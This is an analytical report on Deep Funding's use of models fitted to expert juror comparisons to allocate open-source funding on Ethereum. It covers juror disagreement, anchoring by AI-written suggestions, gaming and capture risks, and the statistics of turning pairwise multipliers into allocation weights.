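# Letting models trained on expert judgments allocate funding: accountability, capture and gaming

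## Why funders train models on expert judgments

Some funders ask experts to judge only a small sample of candidates, then train a model on those judgments and use its predictions for the rest. The practice is new, and its clearest current example is Deep Funding, which divides money among the open-source software projects behind Ethereum, a blockchain network. Research funders and assessors have tried the same idea on grant proposals and journal articles.

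Funders train models on expert judgments mainly because experts don't have time to judge everything themselves. In Deep Funding, an expert called a juror is given two software projects, picks the one that matters more to Ethereum and says how many times more it matters. The GG24 funding round has 98 projects, which make 4,753 possible pairs. Its organisers estimate in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that each comparison takes 2 to 20 minutes, so one juror would need 158 to 1,584 hours to compare every pair. Each project also relies on other packages, called its dependencies. Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' voting app, writes in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that he started with 13,099 pairings of a project with a dependency and then removed the irrelevant ones.

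The first phase of data collection produced only about 650 comparisons from 45 jurors over roughly nine months. Niemerg then rebuilt the app and opened it to the public in December 2025, with some publicity from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. About 20 people answered all the questions in the next three months. Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of motivation, which a better interface could not fix.

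Funders have other ways to choose among many applicants. They can appoint a grant committee, but the GG24 organisers object that a committee concentrates control and cannot keep up with many applicants or frequent payments. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source work, has mostly used quadratic funding, which divides a matching pool among projects according to both the number of donors and the size of their donations. This method can handle many projects because donors do the evaluating, but it also rewards projects for rallying supporters or creating fake ones.

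Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta make a different complaint in *Deep Funding*, arguing that the neutral funding systems now in use spread money too evenly. In one round of Octant, another Ethereum funding programme, an analytics dashboard received as much as Protocol Guild, which they describe as a collection of all the core client software that runs the network. They consider this acceptable for small one-time grants but not for millions of dollars in recurring funding. A model fitted to expert judgments is meant to apply a committee's knowledge at roughly the scale of a crowd.

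### What a learned evaluator is

A learned evaluator is a model that someone has trained, or chosen from several, to reproduce the judgments human experts would give. In one UK experiment, researchers trained models on the scores that expert panels had given to journal articles in the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that steers public research money to universities. A Deep Funding contestant, by contrast, may write down a number for each project without training anything on jurors' answers. That entry still counts as a learned evaluator if the organisers choose it because it agrees best with the jury.

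People easily confuse a model trained on expert judgments with one trained on outcomes. Suppose a funder records which of its old grants led to software that people still used five years later, and trains a model to predict that. This model can disagree with the experts and turn out to be right, whereas a learned evaluator is trained to match the experts even where they are wrong. Notation from Yeung and colleagues makes the difference exact. Let *w* be the share of credit a project truly deserves, which they say nobody can measure in practice, and let *ŵ* be the jurors' estimate of it. On average, *ŵ* equals *w* + *b*, where *b* is the jurors' bias, so a model that predicts the jurors perfectly reproduces *b* along with *w*.

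Funders train models on expert judgments partly because they have no outcome to train on. As David Gasquez points out in *Deep Funding*, software that anyone may use for free has no price. A library that prevents disasters also leaves little evidence of the disasters it prevented. Without an outcome, the only available test of a model is whether it agrees with the expert jury. Gasquez, who has competed in the project's contests, lists among its open problems that no process checks how good the funding shares are once they exist, and that the project still needs a falsifiable hypothesis about what would make it better than the alternatives.

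A funder can also give a general language model written instructions, without fitting it to past expert decisions. Deep Funding itself appears to have been reviewed this way when it applied for a grant. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding* (2025), a record of that application, includes an "AI Review" that goes through a list of criteria, including a significant contribution to Ethereum's infrastructure. The funder won't know how closely such a review agrees with experts until someone compares the two.

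Real systems mix these types. Niemerg's app shows jurors a summary of each project written by a language model, alongside a recommended winner and a suggested multiplier. Some of the "expert" data therefore reflects a machine's opinion before any evaluator is trained on it. Contestants also mix methods. In the forum thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant describes fitting a model to the public juror comparisons, blending in a starting estimate that several AI agents had agreed on, and letting another agent make small final edits. Other entrants rely on repository statistics such as age and popularity.

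### How much the model decides

Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) describes a spectrum from software that advises people to software that makes binding decisions with little oversight. The cases in this report fall into three degrees of delegation, and a mistake has different consequences in each.

A model can advise people, who then make the decision. One Gitcoin programme in 2025 worked roughly this way. *GG24 Solutions Development Grants Retrospective* (LuukDAO, 2025) reports that the programme allocated up to $155,000 to 19 projects through human evaluation combined with AI-assisted analysis. People can overrule bad advice, but advice they read before forming a view may also shape that view. Niemerg wanted some of this effect and meant the app's suggestions as an anchor for jurors who had no sense of what a reasonable multiplier looked like.

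A model can also screen out candidates before the experts see them. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain has piloted models that flag research proposals unlikely to pass expert review, with people checking the flagged ones. The typical mistake is a false rejection, where the model screens out a candidate that full expert review would have kept. False rejections are hard to count because the funder never learns what the experts would have said unless it sends some rejected candidates to them anyway.

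Alternatively, the model can set the amounts. Each recipient gets an allocation weight, a share of the fund between 0 and 1, and the weights in a pool add up to 1. An error in one recipient's weight therefore changes what the others receive. In a pool of $350,000, a weight that is too high by 0.01 leaves the other recipients with $3,500 less in total.

Deep Funding has used models in all these ways at once. It used them for suggestions to jurors and for payment weights, and a model also did much of the screening for GG24. The organisers had gathered 201 candidate repositories (a repository is the online folder that holds a project's code). The winning model from an earlier trial picked 80. People then removed those that were inactive or described themselves as apps rather than infrastructure, which left 53. Adding 44 repositories from the trial and Deep Funding's own repository brought the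 total to 98.

### Deep Funding from 2024 to 2026

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, provided the first $250,000 in December 2024. According to Gitcoin, $170,000 was for software projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for models whose builders published their code.

The money moves through a graph that shows which software depends on which. Ethereum is at the top, the projects it relies on directly (seed nodes) are below it, and each seed node's own dependencies (child nodes) are below that. Each link has a weight, the share of credit for the upper item that belongs to the lower one. Each seed node also has an originality score, the share of credit it keeps for its own work. Yeung and colleagues suggest about 0.2 for the Brave browser, which its developers built from Google's Chromium code, and 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language designed to depend on little else.

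In an example from the GG24 organisers, go-ethereum, a program that runs the network, has a weight of 0.1 in a $350,000 round and so receives $35,000. With an originality score of 80%, it keeps $28,000, and the remaining $7,000 is divided among its dependencies according to their own weights.

No jury could fill in such a graph by hand. According to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), the original plan covered about 30 direct dependencies of Ethereum and about 5,000 child dependencies, and Gitcoin puts the number of links at around 40,000. The organisers therefore asked model builders to propose a weight for every link and jurors to judge a sample. The proposals closest to the jury's answers would win, under a scoring formula that converts multipliers into errors. The first contest had a deadline of 30 June 2025. Its announcement, *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, offered $30,000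 to model builders and another $20,000 to people who improved the contest's design.

A smaller trial followed in late 2025, with 45 repositories and, by the organisers' count, 700 juror comparisons. (One organiser later pointed a forum reader to a public file of 628, with more held in reserve.) The organisers tested two methods on the same data: a contest with 30 entries, in which the winning model's predictions determined how the money was divided, and a prediction market, in which traders staked more than $10,000 on the jurors' judgments and gained or lost depending on how accurate their predictions were.

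In GG24, the trial's winning model screened the candidates and supplied the opening weights, and market prices then set the final weights. Under Gitcoin's *About This Round*, an evaluator's judgment may override the market only where someone suspects manipulation or prices swing widely. The $350,000 came from the Ethereum Foundation and Gitcoin. A planning thread, *GG24 Domains and Gitcoin Matching Pre-Ratification*, also records a $175,000 commitment from Buterin to the wider developer-tooling programme.

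At the time of the organisers' status update, about 50 people had supplied some 500 evaluations, and model builders had placed $1,500 in trades. So little trading in a market meant to divide $350,000 suggests that the opening weights, which a model wrote, still largely determined how the money would be divided. The organisers planned to finalise the allocations when Gitcoin's next round, GG25, ended. A contest for model builders on the top-level weights closed on 19 June 2026, and one entrant who wrote in afterwards was still waiting for the final ranking.

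### Buterin's case for a market of models

Buterin calls the general scheme distilled human judgment. Models answer every question, a jury checks a small sample, and the models that best match the jury determine the remaining answers. The builders do not know in advance which questions the jury will answer, so in principle their models have to do well on all of them.

A funder could more simply pick one capable AI system and put it in charge of the money. Buterin's objection rests on an idea he set out in a 2020 essay for Nakamoto. A mechanism is credibly neutral if people can see, just from its design, that it does not favour or disfavour anyone in particular. It has to look fair to a large and suspicious public, since people who doubt it will leave. He gave four rules for building one:

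- Write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism.
- Publish the rules, and let anyone verify that the operators follow them.
- Keep it simple.
- Do not change it too often.

The third and fourth rules guard against hidden favours. Buterin argued that a designer with fifty interacting settings can probably find a combination that produces whatever result they want, which is much harder with only one or two. Frequent changes give the designer the same opportunity again, because the designer now knows who stands to gain.

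In a 2025 essay, Buterin wrote that a large language model meets none of the four criteria. Training builds in preferences about particular people and outcomes. Publishing the model's parameters lets outsiders run it, but they still cannot tell why it ranks one project above another. It has billions of parameters, and developers replace it every few months. Buterin would therefore keep AI out of the rules and use a short, fixed rule to score any set of answers against the jury's. Anyone could enter a model, however opaque. A model that secretly favours its builder's friends should lose to one that does not, provided that the jury's sample reveals the bias.

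This is a good argument about the scoring rule, but it doesn't cover all of Deep Funding. People still choose the candidates and the jurors. The GG24 organisers added some repositories by hand on the advice of experts. They also added Deep Funding's own repository so that the mechanism could help pay for itself, although the first rule is meant to exclude such entries. Three linked markets with a contest attached are not very simple, and the organisers moved from contest to market within a year.

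The jury is the harder problem. Buterin's example of a mechanism that fails the test is a government committee handing out $1 billion to people trying to cure cancer. A jury that the organisers recruit is also a committee. It judges fewer cases than a committee that decides every grant, but it can influence more funding decisions because the model extends its judgments to projects it never reviewed.

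Buterin did not treat neutrality as the only goal. A neutral mechanism can still work terribly, and he would accept an imperfectly neutral one for a while if nothing better existed, with safeguards such as rewards that fade unless people renew them. Another question is whether the models are needed. Gasquez asks why the organisers do not skip the market and pay out directly on the comparisons once they have enough to link all the projects. This seems a fair challenge for 98 projects. The case for a model is much stronger for the thousands of dependencies beneath them, most of which no juror will ever examine.

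### Gaming, capture and accountability

When a learned evaluator allocates funding, people can game it by changing its inputs or what it measures to get more money without deserving more. For example, a developer might make a popular project depend on another of their own packages that it doesn't need, so that the package appears in the dependency graph to deserve funding too. Gitcoin lists unnecessary dependencies and copies of popular projects among the ways to inflate a position in the graph.

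A funding process is captured when a group that benefits from its decisions controls it. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose developers of one kind of software hold most of the seats on a jury and honestly believe their kind matters most. The best-scoring model will then favor that kind of software when it rates thousands of packages that none of them has looked at.

Accountability is a named party's duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Suppose a package receives no funding. Its maintainer, the person who looks after it, has recourse if the round's organisers must give them reasons and a board can order the organisers to correct a mistake. A learned evaluator makes it harder to say who owes the explanation, because the jurors compared other projects, the model's builder was only predicting the jurors' judgments, and the organisers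 applied a rule they had published in advance.

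## Collecting the expert judgments

Asking jurors for the ratio between two projects avoids two problems with asking for each project's share of the fund. In GG24, the shares would be 98 numbers adding up to 1, with an average of about 0.01. To choose between 0.01 and 0.02 for one project, a juror would need a view of the other 97, and adding a project later would change the shares. With ratios, someone who knows only Solidity and Remix, a browser-based editor for writing Solidity programs, can say which matters more and by how much. Jurors can also divide up the work, because a statistical fit can later combine their answers into one set of weights. If one juror compares A with B and another compares B with C, the fit estimates the ratio between A and C, even though no juror compared them directly.

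### How often jurors agree

The published figures on Deep Funding's jurors come from overlapping datasets, and they are easy to mix up.

| Dataset | Judgments | Jurors |
|---|---|---|
| First months of collection, December 2024 to March 2025 | 611 | 51 |
| The whole first phase, as Niemerg counts it | about 650 | 45 |
| The late-2025 trial, as the organisers count it | 700 (the public file has 628) | not given |
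| Comparisons given to contestants in that trial | 407 | 37 |
| GG24, at the organisers' status update | about 500 | 50 |

The 51 jurors in the top row are the sum of 30 who compared Ethereum's main projects and 21 who compared those projects' dependencies. Anyone who did both probably counts twice, which may be why Niemerg has fewer jurors and more judgments.

Agreement can be measured only on pairs that more than one juror judged. In the 611 judgments, exactly two jurors had voted on 60 pairs of main projects, and they picked the same winner 63% of the time. On 28 pairs of dependencies, they agreed 89% of the time. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so 63% is not impressive, and with only 60 pairs the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 74%. Later counts were similar. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors disagreed about the winner 40% of the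 time. Gasquez, who analysed the 407 comparisons for his contest entry in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, found unanimous verdicts on 58% of the pairs that more than one juror had seen.

The 89% looks much better, but it may mostly reflect how easy the questions were rather than jurors' ability to handle thousands of dependencies. Main projects are all important and fairly similar, whereas the early dependency lists mixed essential libraries with build tools, test software and formatting packages. Two jurors will readily agree that a library the network can't run without matters more than one that tidies up code. Their agreement is little help in deciding how to divide money among the five or six most important dependencies. Niemerg considers the pairwise comparison of dependencies largely a failure for this reason, and the later app dropped it.

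Jurors who took longer did not visibly do better. While designing the process, people had argued for anything from five seconds to ten minutes per pair. The median was 2.8 minutes for main projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies. On main projects, the time a juror took had no relation to the size of the multiplier. When two jurors judged the same pair of dependencies, the slower one typically gave a smaller multiplier, but they rarely picked different winners. The times are measured from one vote to the next, so they include typing and breaks. Nobody knows the right answers either, so the similarity between slow and fast answers doesn't show that they were equally good.

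Thin coverage is a larger worry. Gasquez counted 321 different pairs among the 407 comparisons, and 78.5% of those pairs were seen by only one juror each. The median juror answered 12 questions, and the six busiest cast 28% of all votes.

### Asking "how much more?"

Most of the problems have come from the multipliers. Niemerg found that the median multiplier in the first phase was 5, but the median ratio between two projects was 1.8 in the set of weights that best fitted all the comparisons together. He concluded that jurors overestimate differences by a factor of roughly three.

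Some of that gap would appear even if no juror exaggerated. Suppose every juror answers 5, and two jurors disagree about the winner 40% of the time, as Niemerg found. We would expect that rate if about 72% of jurors favoured one project and 28% the other. Averaging their answers on a logarithmic scale, on which "five times more" and "five times less" cancel out, gives 5 to the power of 0.72 − 0.28, or about 2. The real fit is more complicated, since it links many pairs and limits the pull of extreme answers, but disagreement alone seems able to explain most of the distance from 5 to 1.8. Giving jurors a shared sense of scale would therefore address exaggeration but only hide honest disagreement.

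There is separate evidence that people are bad at putting numbers on these differences. Gasquez found jurors whose ratings were inconsistent with each other. His example is a juror who rates A three times as good as B and B twice as good as C, which implies that A is six times as good as C, but who then rates A only twice as good as C. He found no juror whose choices of winner formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. That result is encouraging but weak, because 47 projects make 1,081 pairs, and a juror who answers 12 of them will seldom have compared every pair in any group of three projects.

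Extreme multipliers can also move a lot of money. One juror rated Solidity 999 times more valuable than Remix, and after Niemerg reconciled that answer with all the others, Solidity's share came to roughly 25% of all funding. On a logarithmic scale, an answer of 999 counts about as much as four answers of 5 combined. The juror could not see this effect in the app, so nobody knows whether it was intended. Gasquez recalculated project scores from the contest data, leaving out one juror at a time. Removing one heavy-handed juror's 17 comparisons, about 4% of the data, changed the scores by 34% on average. Removing the next most influential juror, who had answered 23 questions, changed them by 5%. Gasquez's list of open problems also mentions that the pilot gave about 30% to the repository for Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the documents that specify changes to the network, and that jurors did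 not find this reasonable.

One fix is to ask jurors only which project matters more, not by how much. *The Pairwise Paradigm*, an essay on an Ethereum research forum, accepts that some preferences are stronger than others but doubts that anyone can measure the difference. If multipliers mostly record a juror's mood or personality, someone has to clean them up afterwards, which gives power back to the people running the round. The essay argues that this is already happening in Deep Funding. A commenter disagreed, saying that people do want some things more than others by particular amounts but can't easily tell what those amounts are, and that asking for an order is one convenient way to get some of that information.

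The GG24 organisers kept the multiplier because they feared that answers without it would spread the money too evenly. They also thought an even spread would reward anyone who splits one project into several repositories, since each piece would collect close to a full share. Both fears are reasonable, but there are other ways to address them. Gasquez suggests fixing in advance how much each rank receives, with the most going to the top project, and asking jurors only for the order. The organisers, rather than the jurors, would then decide how unequal the payments should be, and they would have to do so openly. The organisers have said they would like to try a jury that only picks winners. Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours trusting a juror's choice of winner more than the multiplier attached to it. Gasquez built one version of his later GG24 entry on that principle, as he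 explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*.

### Finding people to ask

Each GG24 juror had to make ten comparisons and three judgments of originality. About 50 people logged in to Verdict, Niemerg's app, and about 20 of them finished. The organisers' figure of 50 evaluators therefore probably includes many who gave up partway.

Some jurors gave up over small details. To log in, a juror needed a name from the Ethereum Name Service, which gives accounts readable names, and looking one up could take ten seconds. Niemerg's early version also asked jurors for the least valuable project. They found this uncomfortable and hard to answer without reading the whole list, so he removed the question. Finding a project similar in value to a given one was harder than comparing two random ones, though he had expected it to be easier.

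Fixing such things helped only a little. According to Niemerg, the public announcement brought visitors who looked around and left, and most of the answers came from people whom Devansh Mehta, one of the round's organisers, had contacted personally. In Niemerg's assessment, the best answers came from sessions in which Mehta went through the questions with a project's maintainers, in person or on a call. Almost all the judgments about dependencies came from these sessions. There is no answer key to check that assessment against, though a maintainer plausibly gives a more considered answer when talking it through. But Mehta was also running the round, and he sits on the committee that decides which judgments count. The sessions also don't scale, because a round with 98 projects would need 98 of them, and more whenever the list changes.

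Deep Funding pays people to predict what jurors will say, but it does not pay the jurors, who got social recognition instead. Traders can keep their profits, the contest on dependency weights had $5,000 in prizes, and Gitcoin set aside $25,000 for the company that hosts the contests. Niemerg proposes that a project receive money only after somebody connected with it has completed the questions. This would produce at least 98 finished sets of answers from people who know the field, nearly five times as many as the round had when he wrote. It would also fill the jury with people whose own income depends on the result. Even an honest maintainer may be a poor judge of a rival, or of how much credit their own project should pass on to the packages it depends on. Paying outsiders for their time would avoid that conflict, though a flat fee would attract people who rush through the questions for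 the money.

### A language model's opinion in the form

Niemerg added AI help to Verdict because jurors were comparing projects they barely knew. They liked the summaries best, and one called them "the BEST part of the app." When he first asked a language model to describe a repository, it produced promotional boilerplate. So he told the model where each project stood in an existing ranking and gave it four sample texts showing how to write about projects at different levels. The resulting summaries are more factual, with figures such as a program's share of the network instead of praise. But they are less neutral than they look, because the ranking influenced how important each project sounds before the juror has compared anything.

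The ranking was Gasquez's, and the suggestions are based on it too. Niemerg first tried having a model imitate the ten most prolific jurors, but the imitations favoured whichever project came first and defaulted to round multipliers like 5. He then calculated each comparison from Gasquez's weights, put the result in the prompt and told the model to disagree with it less than 10% of the time. A juror reading a suggestion is therefore mostly reading Gasquez's ranking, with a language model's explanation attached. Gasquez's published weights for GG24 apparently came from language models as well. A contestant who used them in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* traces them to Arbitron, a tool Gasquez built to have several models compare projects in pairs.

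This is awkward because Gasquez also competes in the contests. Niemerg published the arrangement and invited other model builders to supply suggestions, but none did. Even so, any contestant would benefit if the jury had just read that contestant's ranking.

The order of the list may also influence jurors' picks. In Verdict, jurors are first asked to pick the three most valuable projects from a list sorted by estimated value. Niemerg likes this question because it yields many comparisons at once. Each of the three projects chosen from 98 implicitly beats the 95 not chosen, which makes 285 comparisons. However, several jurors told him they did not know all 98 projects, and one noticed that those at the top got far more attention. Many of the 285 comparisons may therefore just repeat the estimates used to sort the list.

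Suggestions are most extensive for dependencies. Filtering left 5,314 project-dependency pairs, and Niemerg had a language model work out how each project's code used each dependency. For every project, the model then compared random pairs of dependencies, arguing for each one before choosing, and a fit turned its choices into weights. A maintainer sees the dependencies in a table with these weights already filled in and changes the ones that look wrong, typically four to seven entries out of as many as 70. The same weights served as opening prices in the prediction market.

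The organisers later published the finished weights for three projects, 162 numbers in total, and contestants soon noticed how much of the AI's work was still in them. One contestant trained a model made of many small decision trees on those numbers, and reported that 60% of its feature importance, a measure of how much each input helps a model fit its data, came from the AI's own ranking of the dependencies. The model started from the AI's weights and predicted only the correction, so the 60% means that the AI's ranking was the best guide to where maintainers changed the numbers and by how much, not that 60% of the jury's answer came from the AI. We would expect this result if maintainers edited the top of the table and left the rest alone, though the top weights also have the most room to move. The model was also not very reliable. On a project it had not seen, its average error was 0.015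 per dependency, while the average weight was 0.019.

Another contestant in the same thread, Anas, guessed that most maintainers had started from the AI's weights and changed only a few values. Blending in other public signals reduced the error by only 12%, even though the blend was tuned on the same answers it was meant to predict.

For Prysm, a program that runs the Ethereum network, three dependencies have exactly 0.20 each and a fourth has 0.10, followed by values like 0.0363. The maintainers seem to have entered the round numbers by hand and left the others as calculated. If so, they chose only four of the 70 numbers themselves. Those four account for 70% of the money that Prysm passes on, so a maintainer can decide where most of the money goes by changing a few numbers.

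### Were the suggestions accurate, or did jurors follow them?

The final weights may resemble the AI's because the AI was right. Several maintainers told Niemerg that it had correctly identified their three to five most critical dependencies, and it did so for nearly every project. Maintainers also corrected it when they knew better. One argued that a dependency should get a higher weight because of upcoming work on the network that the AI had no information about.

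Results from the trial support the same conclusion. Those jurors used the older app, which showed no suggestions that could have anchored them. Gasquez still held first place on the public leaderboard for most of that contest using comparisons by language models and no juror data. So language models can predict the choices of people who have not seen their suggestions, at least for well-known main projects. No comparable test exists for dependencies, because the older app collected so little usable data on them.

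But the weights would also resemble the AI's if the jurors had been anchored, meaning that they started from the AI's numbers and adjusted them too little. The maintainers who praised the AI's choice of top dependencies were looking at its sorted list when they did so. Because the AI's starting weights are public, anyone can check which of the 162 numbers changed. But a maintainer may have left a number unchanged because they agreed with it, had no opinion, or had grown tired partway through the list.

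An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The organisers would randomly give half the maintainers the current table and the other half the same dependencies in random order with the weights left blank, then measure how far each group's answers are from the AI's. If the AI is accurate, maintainers with blank forms should arrive at roughly the same weights. If the form is anchoring them, only the pre-filled answers should be close to the AI's. The organisers could also give a third group a table with some of the large and small weights swapped, which maintainers should correct if they are really checking.

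With 98 projects and one maintainer each, two groups would have at most 49 people each, enough to detect a large effect. The organisers would also have to track who quits, because filling in a blank table of 70 rows is tedious and those who finish may be unusually knowledgeable. The comparisons between main projects are easier to test. Verdict could hide its suggestion on five of each juror's ten questions, chosen at random. Twenty jurors would then give 100 answers with suggestions and 100 without. That should be enough to detect a rise in agreement with the AI from 60% to 80%, but not from 60% to 65%.

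*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports almost the same experiment on a different task. 410 online workers labelled quotes from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, with themes from a fixed list. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, and some saw those labels already highlighted in the form. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but felt more confident.

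The effect on testing was just as large. GPT-4 was scored on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrong labels. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 when compared with the unassisted answers and 0.79 when compared with answers from people who had seen its suggestions. All five workers also agreed with one another much more often when they had seen the same highlighted labels. A fall in disagreement among Verdict's jurors from the first phase's 40% would therefore not be enough to prove that their judgments have become more reliable.

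Online workers labelling strangers' quotes are easier to sway than a maintainer who has worked on Prysm for years, and Schroeder and colleagues say that domain experts might behave differently. Comparing main projects is closer to the online workers' task because it is also a matter of opinion. Niemerg added the suggestions because few jurors know all the projects well.

People also miss errors in AI suggestions when they can check the facts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables of companies' carbon emissions. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. People caught 82% of the mistyped numbers, but only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Each person saw ten tables, so these percentages rest on few examples. Everyone saw suggestions,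 so the study can't show how much the suggestions changed people's answers. If maintainers behave similarly, they will notice an absurd weight more easily than a plausible one that rests on a misunderstanding of what the dependency does.

Maintainers using Verdict's table are also asked to supply a new number for every entry they reject. Beck and colleagues tested this too, and found that people who had to type in the right value flagged fewer errors than people who only had to mark the entry as wrong. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly differed, at 68% against 66%. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no measurable difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did, which is a concern for a project whose volunteers presumably like the idea of AI-assisted funding.

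Given the large effect in Schroeder's experiment, Verdict's suggestions probably have some influence on jurors, but the trial results make it hard to believe that the AI is simply wrong. How much of the resemblance comes from influence and how much from the AI's accuracy is unknown, and the answers already collected aren't enough to tell. In future rounds, Verdict could ask jurors for their own answer and save it before showing the suggestion and letting them revise, which would be simpler than a full experiment. Jurors would keep the help they like, and the organisers would have a set of answers given without a model's help.

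## Turning a few comparisons into thousands of weights

To turn jurors' multipliers into shares of a fund, Deep Funding gives each project a score on a logarithmic scale, where ratios become differences. If a juror says that project A deserves four times as much as B, A's score should exceed B's by the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Each answer adds one such equation. Jurors contradict each other, so no set of scores satisfies all the equations. The simplest compromise is least squares, which picks the scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Raising *e* to the power of each score undoes the logarithm, and dividing each result by their total gives allocation weights that add up to 1.

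Contestants usually call this a Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. The original method uses only which item won each comparison, while Deep Funding's version also uses the size of the multiplier, so it is closer to ordinary regression.

Suppose jurors say that A deserves four times as much as B, B twice as much as C, and A five times as much as C. The first two answers imply that A deserves eight times as much as C, which conflicts with the third. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between 8 and 5 is 0.47, and least squares spreads it evenly, so each answer changes by about 0.16. The fitted ratios are 3.4, 1.7 and 5.8 instead of 4, 2 and 5. The resulting weights are 0.683 for A, 0.200 for B and 0.117 for C.

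### How Deep Funding scores an entry

The contest in the late-2025 trial applied the same squared error to the entries. If a juror preferred A to B with multiplier *m*, an entry that gave them weights w(A) and w(B) had this error:

[ln(w(A) / w(B)) − ln *m*]²

The entry's score was its average error over many comparisons, so lower was better. An entry with the weights from the example would have an error of about 0.02 against a juror who said A deserves five times as much as C, and about 26 against a juror who said 999 times as much.

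*Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes how one contestant, duemelin, calculated the best result any entry could achieve on the public answers. Duemelin ignored all outside information and searched for the 45 scores that best fitted 374 comparisons. The lowest average error was 4.22, which corresponds to missing a juror's multiplier by a factor of nearly eight. Much of that error comes from extreme answers, which squaring magnifies. But no other set of weights fits those answers better under this formula, so much of the error comes from disagreement among jurors rather than from the models. The best-fitting weights gave 16.8% to the repository for Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 15.7% to go-ethereum and 10.5% to Solidity.

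GG24's organisers scored entries differently. They fitted the jurors' answers into a single set of weights, then added up the absolute differences between those weights and the entry's. A total of 0.2 means that the entry puts 10% of the money in the wrong place, because every dollar too many for one project is also a dollar too few for another and is counted twice. This rule puts more emphasis on large projects than the trial's formula did. Mistakenly doubling a project's weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds a hundred times as much to the total as doubling one from 0.001 to 0.002, whereas the trial's formula treated the two mistakes as equally serious.

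### One answer of 999

Extreme answers can distort a least-squares fit. If the juror who compared A with C had said 999 instead of 5, the weights in the example would become 0.948, 0.047 and 0.005. A would get 20 times as much as B, although the only juror who compared those two said 4.

Huber loss limits this effect. It squares small errors, as least squares does, but beyond a chosen threshold the penalty grows only linearly. For an error *u* and a threshold *δ*, the penalty is ½*u*² when |*u*| ≤ *δ* and *δ*(|*u*| − ½*δ*) otherwise. An answer far from all the others therefore has no more influence on the scores than one just past the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to missing a multiplier by a factor of about 1.65.

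However, Huber loss can discount an outlying answer only when there is enough other evidence to identify it. In the example with 999, the answers form a single loop in which A deserves 8 times as much as C by one route and 999 times as much by the other, and nothing in the data favours either route. With a threshold of 0.5, a range of weights fits equally well, including the least-squares result and the much less extreme 0.835, 0.127 and 0.038. Which of these a program reports depends on where its search began.

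The method works properly once a second juror has judged the same pair. The last three rows of this table keep the original answer of 5 and add 999 as a fourth answer.

| Jurors' answers | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4B, B = 2C, A = 5C | least squares | 0.683 | 0.200 | 0.117 |
| A = 4B, B = 2C, A = 999C | least squares | 0.948 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
| A = 4B, B = 2C, A = 5C, A = 999C | least squares | 0.888 | 0.093 | 0.019 |
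| The same four | Huber, threshold 0.5 | 0.730 | 0.181 | 0.089 |
| The same four | Huber, threshold 2.0 | 0.837 | 0.126 | 0.038 |

With the lower threshold, the extreme answer barely changes the result. But someone has to choose that threshold, and the choice affects how the money is divided. In a $350,000 pool, C would get about $31,000 with a threshold of 0.5, $13,000 with 2.0 and $7,000 under least squares. *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* describes one contestant's software, which has a default threshold of 1.0 and a suggested range of 0.5 to 2.0.

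Deep Funding has used both methods. Yeung and colleagues report that in the trial, the prediction market used Huber loss while the contest kept squared errors, so the two could have different right answers even when they used the same comparisons. Gasquez puts "ground truth" in quotation marks when he describes this step, which is reasonable because the models' target depends partly on the jurors' opinions and partly on the organisers' choice of formula.

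Neither method helps a project that appears in only one comparison. The fit can match that answer exactly without fitting any other answer worse, so a lone 999 is not reduced at all. A ridge penalty, which pulls scores toward zero, does reduce it. If one juror has rated two projects 999 times apart and there is no other evidence, a penalty weighted equally with the squared error lowers the fitted ratio to about 100. A team from Bhutan that joined the trial with about five hours left used this method. When the team left out jurors who answered rarely or contradicted themselves, its predictions of held-back answers got worse. With so few answers available, even those from unreliable jurors seem to have been useful.

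### Projects that no comparison reaches

The comparisons must also link all the candidates, directly or through others. Suppose jurors compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D. Adding 1 to the scores of both A and B leaves every error unchanged, yet it multiplies their weights relative to C and D by 2.7. The data determine how A and B should split their money, but not how much the pair should get.

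Linking 98 projects takes at least 97 comparisons. With exactly that many, each link would depend on one juror's judgment, and there would be no other comparisons to check it against.

GG24 contestants had to weight 98 projects, but the 171 comparisons the organisers released in June 2026 covered only 59 of them. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant called Ash describes fitting weights for those 59 with Huber loss. The results almost exactly matched the weights the organisers had already published for 50 of them, with a total error of 0.0064. This confirms the formula but doesn't show how to weight the other 39 projects, so Ash had to assume what total share they deserved. Ash's three final entries gave them 18.85%, 21.01% and 24.5%. In a $350,000 pool, the lowest and highest of these shares differ by nearly $20,000. The assumption also affects funding for the 59 compared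 projects, because all 98 share one pool.

Even some projects included in the comparisons had uncertain weights. The fit gave surprisingly large weights to Vyper, a programming language, and Viem, a library that connects applications to Ethereum. Ash concluded that earlier estimates had been too low. Another contestant, wizofoz09, considered the same weights implausible and scaled them down. Either could be right, because there were 171 comparisons for 59 projects, and each project appeared in only about six on average.

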